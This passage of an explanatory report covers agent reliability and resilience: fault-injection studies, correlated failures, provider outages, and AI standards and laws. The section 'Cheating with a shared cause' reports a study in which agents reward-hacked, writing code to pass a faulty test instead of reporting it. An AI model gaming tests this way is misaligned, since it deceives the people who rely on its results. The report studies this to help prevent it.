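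Measuring exposure in tool calls can make a worse agent look better. Suppose the old refund agent makes 10 tool calls per complaint and fails on 2 complaints in 1,000, which is 0.20 failures per 1,000 calls. A new version makes 20 calls per complaint and fails on 3 complaints in 1,000, which is 0.15 failures per 1,000 calls. The company should measure failures per complaint instead, because customers experience 50% more failures with the new version even though its failure rate per call is 25% lower.

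Failure is also defined more broadly. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by invalid reasoning, since the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time. This is hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, an agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Checking whether each claim matches a company record is more practical.

### Breaking agents on purpose

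Engineers can test agents with fault injection, as web companies do with their servers. AgentChaos, a tool released in 2026, intercepts the traffic between an agent and its model and alters the model's responses. It can return a server error, delay the response, empty it, garble it or cut it off at 30% of its length. Some faults occur once and others on every call. Its developers tried 65 such settings on five agent systems. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, four of the systems lost this many percentage points of success on average:

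| Model | MapCoder (pipeline) | MAD (debate) | AutoGen (conversation) | EvoMAC (evolutionary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

The developers' figures only partly support their conclusion that the systems rank the same with all four models, and that architecture rather than the model therefore determines robustness. With every model, the pipeline lost about twice as much as any other system, probably because each stage passes its damaged output to the next. But the order of the other three systems varied by model. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with every other model.

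Truncated responses did the most damage because they looked like valid output. Server errors and timeouts did less because the systems detected them and tried again. Automated diagnosis identified truncated responses only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that language models examining 275 records of agent runs were also poor at identifying which fault had occurred and where.

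In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same division between visible and silent faults. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each step used earlier results, and planted five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and always recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right final answer 30% of the time. It never reached the right answer when its context contained wrong information, when other agents' outputs conflicted, or when it acted too early. Retrying didn't help with these three faults because the fault remained.

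The pattern was similar when the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan application, although recovery from tool faults fell to 70%. It also held for a larger and a smaller Claude model, except that the larger one recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs. A silent or ambiguous fault corrupted an average of 0.9 later steps in a three-step chain and 4.7 in a seven-step chain. Some of this difference follows from the experiment's design, because one wrong number makes every calculation that uses it wrong, whereas a loan officer might notice an absurd income.

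*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five other agent configurations, which passed 86% to 100% of the tests for each kind of tool failure but only 42% to 52% for each kind of bad data. The good robustness scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study may therefore depend on the faults injected, many of which were obvious to the agents.

These experiments don't show how often agents fail in use, because the researchers chose the mix of faults. If truncation lowers the success rate by 50 points on the tasks it affects, but affects only 1 task in 1,000, it lowers the overall rate by 0.05 points. A fault that lowers the success rate by 5 points but affects 1 task in 10 lowers the overall rate by 0.5 points. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tries to make the mix more realistic by basing it on incidents from 1,774 public software repositories. But people don't report every fault publicly,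 so the paper recommends using the result as a stress test, not as a certificate.

### Undoing a failed repair

Retrying is more useful if the system first removes the effects of the failed attempt. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a team of agents that repair faults in cloud services. The system measures the severity of a problem by adding up alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity, each with its own weight. It then works in four steps:

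1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run up to 20 commands that might fix the problem.
3. Keep the result if the severity is no higher than before.
4. Otherwise, restore the recorded state and try something else.

If severity starts at 15 and a bad fix raises it to 30, the system undoes the fix and returns severity to 15. No completed attempt can leave the measured severity above its starting level, as long as the undo is exact and only one agent changes the service at a time.

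The researchers tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Method | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying from the state left by a failed fix took the longest and solved only one more problem than a single attempt. This is strong evidence for undoing a failed fix before retrying in this setting, but the test covered only 13 problems and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model may find the right fix first more often, which would make undoing less useful. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems. In eight of the 18, though, it took advantage of faults that disappeared when it restarted the failed component, whereas a real configuration error would usually remain after a restart.

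The guarantee also has limits. Severity can rise during an attempt, which affects customers even if the system later undoes the changes. The score includes only what the company monitors, so a repair that deletes records without raising an alert would pass. Some actions can't be undone, so STRATUS refuses them or substitutes safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. The refund agent can't unsend an email, but the company could hold each one for ten minutes before sending it.

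### When a second agent adds little

The delivery company might add another agent to catch the first one's mistakes. The benefit depends on whether the two fail on different tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this on retail and financial tasks, using ordinary code to judge the results. In one arrangement, one copy of Mistral Small 24B passed its work to another on 6,000 tasks. The copies failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If the failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%.

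A company that used such a pair as main system and backup would cut its failure rate only from 39.4% to 36.3%. Some errors may have spread when one copy handed its work to the other, but two copies that never saw each other's output still failed together on about 84% of the tasks on which either failed, compared with 90% for the pair with the handoff.

Replacing the second copy with a Google model lowered the figure from 90% to 79%. Different models are therefore better than copies but still far from independent, and using models from different vendors made no consistent difference. These were small models that failed on more than a third of the tasks, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones. The dependence also appeared with a stronger model, though. When Grok 4.5 did the first part of the work, it failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but the agent that received its work failed on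 all 33 too.

The same dependence helps when both agents have to succeed. The two Mistral copies both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, compared with 38.1% if their failures had been independent, because the failures fell on the same tasks. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Multiplying success rates can therefore underestimate the reliability of a chain of agents, and multiplying failure rates can greatly overestimate the reliability of a set of spares.

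Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often agents succeed together instead of assuming that their successes are independent. Four copies of an agent all succeeded on 53% of 717 tasks. Using data on only single agents and pairs, the method certified a joint success rate of at least 25% with 95% confidence. Adding data on groups of three raised this lower bound to 41%. The method gives a cautious figure, but it needs records of the agents working on the same tasks.

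*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out a further limit of voting. If the program that compares the answers fails on 1 task in 100, adding agents can't bring the system's failure rate below 1 in 100.

### Cheating with a shared cause

Agents can also fail together because they share instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test each. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

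In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents who worked alone. Vaid found that the difference came from a line in the teams' instructions, missing from the single agents' instructions, which said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. Agents in teams could also see which of their teammates' submissions had passed, but that record was still empty in the first round, so they could not have been copying anyone.

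The line was a common cause of failure, since it made cheating more likely in both teams and single agents. From the second round, agents could also see in the record which of their teammates' code had passed, so a successful cheat could become an example for the others. If the delivery company wants several agents to check a refund, it should collect each agent's answer before showing that agent the other answers. It should also check its instructions and tests for lines that reward the wrong thing.

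### When the model provider goes down

All the company's agents may use the same commercial model over the internet, so an outage at the provider can stop them all at once. Mishra and colleagues applied failure rates and MTBF to status data from providers such as OpenAI, but providers have changed their models and equipment since that paper came out in 2024. Providers also choose what to report on their status pages, and they may leave out periods when responses were slower or worse. The company can get more relevant figures by logging its own requests and counting how many fail.

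Availability alone is a poor guide for agents that work for hours. Suppose one provider runs for an average of 99 hours between outages and takes an hour to recover, while another runs for 9.9 hours and takes six minutes. Both have an availability of 99%. If outages start at a constant rate, a 12-hour task has an 89% chance of finishing uninterrupted with the first provider and a 30% chance with the second. The first is much better if the agent has to start again after each interruption, but the second may be preferable if the agent saves its progress every few minutes, because each wait is likely to be short.

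Resuming has its own risks. If the connection drops after the agent pays a refund but before it records the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. The company can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so the payment system ignores repeats.

A second provider is a useful fallback if the company has tested its agent with that provider's model, which may respond differently to the same instructions. The two providers may also depend on the same cloud service. Even if they don't, many customers may switch at once and overload the one still working.

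### The missing field records

Most of the evidence on agents comes from simulated tasks or from faults that researchers planted. Pan and colleagues say agent research lacks a shared collection of field records that links each failure to the amount of use, the software version, the tools and permissions, and the way the agents were connected. Lists of incidents can't replace it because they don't record how much the agents were used. For example, *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that one study confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues, but these counts don't show how many tasks the agents completed without a safety failure.

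The records also need to show what people did. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that reliability was the main obstacle for teams developing agents, and that teams dealt with it by limiting what their agents could do alone. Failure rates from these systems describe the agent together with its limits and reviewers. Suppose the refund agent drafts 10,000 refunds, staff correct 300 of them, and 10 wrong ones reach customers. The failure rate is 1 in 1,000 with review and would have been 31 in 1,000 without it. If the company logs only the mistakes that reach customers, it could remove the reviewers without knowing that they had caught 30 of every 31 errors.

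## What do standards and laws require of each?

So far, standards and laws mostly require evidence that a system works under expected conditions and copes with problems its developers can name. Requirements for recovery are fewer and vaguer, and hardly any standard or law requires developers to show that a system can adapt to an event nobody foresaw. Regulators and buyers could require evidence of recovery as well as of correct operation, along with the field records that are missing for agents.

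### NIST's definitions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines them, borrows most of its wording from international standards:

- reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions;
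- robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances;
- resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or to keep functioning through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary.

The first definition is almost the same as Electropedia's. Robustness, which NIST groups with reliability, covers uses that nobody anticipated as well as a known range of disturbances. A robot that stops at the edge of a flood could therefore count as robust, resilient or both.

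NIST gives a second definition of resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. A robot that stops safely on a dry step and stays there for a week meets the first definition but not the second. A buyer who cites the framework in a contract should specify how soon the robot must return to normal operation.

NIST recommends continued testing or monitoring to confirm reliability. Its suggested actions for security and resilience, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, include tracking the rate of anomalous events and the system's downtime. NIST is now revising the framework.

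NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft numbered AI 200-2, adds a method for designing evaluations. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until October 6. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, which the delivery company might follow like this:

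1. Articulate and organise: the company decides it needs to know whether stranded robots would block ambulances in a flood.
2. Define and construct: it chooses a measure, such as the time until the last robot is off the road, and designs a drill.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the drill with 30 robots.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the result supports and what the drill left out.

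The draft also warns that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). If the company rewards operators for answering calls within a minute, for example, they may answer quickly and then leave the robots waiting. There is no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks considers this flexibility a strength. It lets a company test recovery, but it also lets a company skip those tests and makes two suppliers' results hard to compare.

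### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Consistent performance is close to reliability, though the article's title doesn't use that word.

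The article requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This is mostly what reliability engineers call fault tolerance. The article also requires these systems to be resilient to attackers, and it mentions responding to a problem and resolving it only in that requirement.

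Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure rate. Developers have to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. An average could meet that requirement without showing how badly the delivery robot's vision model does on standing water. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests more useful evidence, including a record of error rates and limits, and reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

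The article also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Suppose the delivery robots learn which streets to avoid. Each visit to a safe street has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, after which no robot goes there again. By the time each street would normally have had 100 visits, the robots will have abandoned

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of the safe streets. They can't discover the mistake, because they collect data only where they drive. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs in this way. The delivery company could do so by sending a supervised robot down each abandoned street once a month. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as a cause of distribution shift, alongside outside changes such as a hospital's new X-ray machine.

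### When the European rules apply

High-risk systems don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules, mainly because the technical standards that developers need to show compliance were late, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The delay became law in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

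| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption could discourage adaptation. For example, a patient monitor may lose its exemption if the company redesigns it because it fails on a new kind of patient.

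The 2026 regulation also stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery, which would probably include a pavement delivery robot. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars either, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval law.

### Shrinking the unknown area

Carmakers rely on several voluntary standards, which divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions, such as a robotaxi's camera connector working loose. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks, such as someone taking over the car. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though every part works, such as the car driving into a flood.

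ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by a sensor or algorithm that isn't good enough. A well-known example is a Tesla crash in which the radar missed a crossing lorry's trailer and the camera did not interpret the trailer's white side as an obstacle. The standard also covers remote assistance where it can lead to a safety hazard.

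ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: rain on a street where tests show the car drives well | Area 2: standing water, once tests show that the car drives into it |
| Unknown | Area 4: an odd event that the car would handle, though nobody has checked | Area 3: standing water before anyone has thought of it or met it |

Engineers search for scenarios in area 3 through analysis, simulation and long road tests. Finding one moves it to area 2, and fixing and retesting the car moves it to area 1. Before release, they have to show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting an unknown unsafe one is low enough, according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*. The developer decides what chance is low enough. An earlier draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended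 functionality* (2021), gives the example of an acceptable accident rate based on traffic statistics.

Testing may shrink area 3 very slowly if that area contains many rare hazards. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard and a car meets each kind once in 10 million km, so it meets a hazard of some kind once in 10,000 km. In a million km of testing, engineers would find about 95 kinds. If they fixed all 95, the car would still meet an unknown hazard about once in 11,000 km. They would do better with a fix that also dealt with hazards they hadn't found. A rule to stop before any unfamiliar surface might do this.

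### A safety case, and evidence about the model

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument that evidence must support. According to Underwriters Laboratories, which developed the standard with Philip Koopman, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for performance and no acceptable level of risk.

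The safety case also needs monitoring while the vehicles are in use, through safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) includes both early signs, such as pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect, and later outcomes, such as collisions. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars fail to detect standing water on no more than 1 in 1,000 flooded streets. If they miss it on 3 of the first 500, the claim is probably wrong, because cars that met the limit would do this badly only about 1.4% of the time. The company can then revise its safety argument without waiting for a death. According to UL, the third edition of UL 4600 also adds requirements for how vehicles behave after an incident, which brings the standard closer to resilience engineering.

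Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that a company audits itself and then needs an independent assessor to sign off, but the assessor may be an employee. There is no special certificate, and the company doesn't have to announce that it complies, so outsiders may never see any of this.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), deals more narrowly with AI in road vehicles, mainly machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to build a claim of safety. According to an ISO summary of the draft, the guidance covers the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit failures, testing, and the evidence for the overall safety argument. ISO has already marked it for revision.

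Engineers can use the three documents together. To support a claim that a car stops before standing water, they might use ISO 21448 to find the scenario, and ISO/PAS 8800 to check whether the training data contains enough examples of floods and whether the car needs a separate water sensor. They could then use UL 4600 to connect the results to the claim and choose what to monitor.

### Resilience by design

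Carmakers divide hazards by cause, so no standard makes anyone responsible for recovery from all of them. Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025) argue in *Resilience-By-Design* that connected vehicles need such recovery and that developers have yet to build it systematically into their processes. They found 70 entries for "resilience" in ISO's online database but no resilience standard specific to cars.

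Under this proposal, a team starts from the usual analyses of hazards and security threats, then looks for other disruptions, including combinations of them. It writes a "resilience concept" that states how the car will detect each disruption, limit the loss and recover, and builds those measures into the design. For example, security researchers once took control of a Jeep's brakes and steering through its entertainment system. A resilient car would have detected the attack, isolated the entertainment system, and reconnected it once the weakness was fixed.

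Mpidi Bita and colleagues define resilience as a system's ability to "maintain its intended functionality and availability despite unexpected disruptive events". This definition leaves out recovery, which they elsewhere call the most important property of a resilient system. Their finding about current practice is plausible, but it rests mainly on the lack of a standard, not on a survey of carmakers. They acknowledge that safety and security work often covers resilience implicitly. They have not yet tested their proposal in a detailed case study.

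### What can anyone check?

Some of the claims in these documents are easy to test, while others depend on an argument:

| Claim | Where it matters | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches its declared accuracy | Article 15 | Test it on labelled images |
| The backup takes over when a camera fails | Article 15, ISO 26262 | Disconnect the camera |
| The car handles a known hazard | ISO 21448 | Test many versions of the scenario |
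| The test conditions represent real use | NIST's framework | Argument, supported by field data |
| Unknown hazards are rare enough | ISO 21448 | Long tests, plus an argument that future driving will be similar |
| The system and its staff can adapt to an unforeseen event | No specific requirement | Surprise drills, plus an argument that the skills carry over |

A test showing that a backup takes over after a particular fault is strong evidence that the system can handle that fault. It is much weaker evidence that the system is "as resilient as possible", because nobody can test every fault and the phrase doesn't define when a developer has done enough.

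German approval rules for driverless cars come closest to requiring adaptation. According to Mpidi Bita and colleagues, a manufacturer has to provide evidence that the car can safely control conditions that may occur where it operates but that tests can't represent. Without representative tests, the manufacturer has to rely largely on argument. The requirement is about staying safe, so a car that stops and waits could meet it without recovering or adapting.

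Several texts require developers to learn after an event. ISO 21448 includes monitoring in the field, UL 4600 relies on its safety performance indicators, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. NIST's guidance on cyber-resilient systems makes adapting to attacks and other adverse conditions a goal, but it is only advice for designers. None of these texts specifically requires a company to keep spare operators or to show that operators can improvise.

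Such a requirement is hard to write, because an event is no longer unforeseen once a regulator names it. But a regulator could require a minimum reserve of staff and run drills without revealing the scenario beforehand. For example, it might jam the robots' satellite signals one year and close half the town's pavements the next, each time measuring how long the company took to clear the roads.
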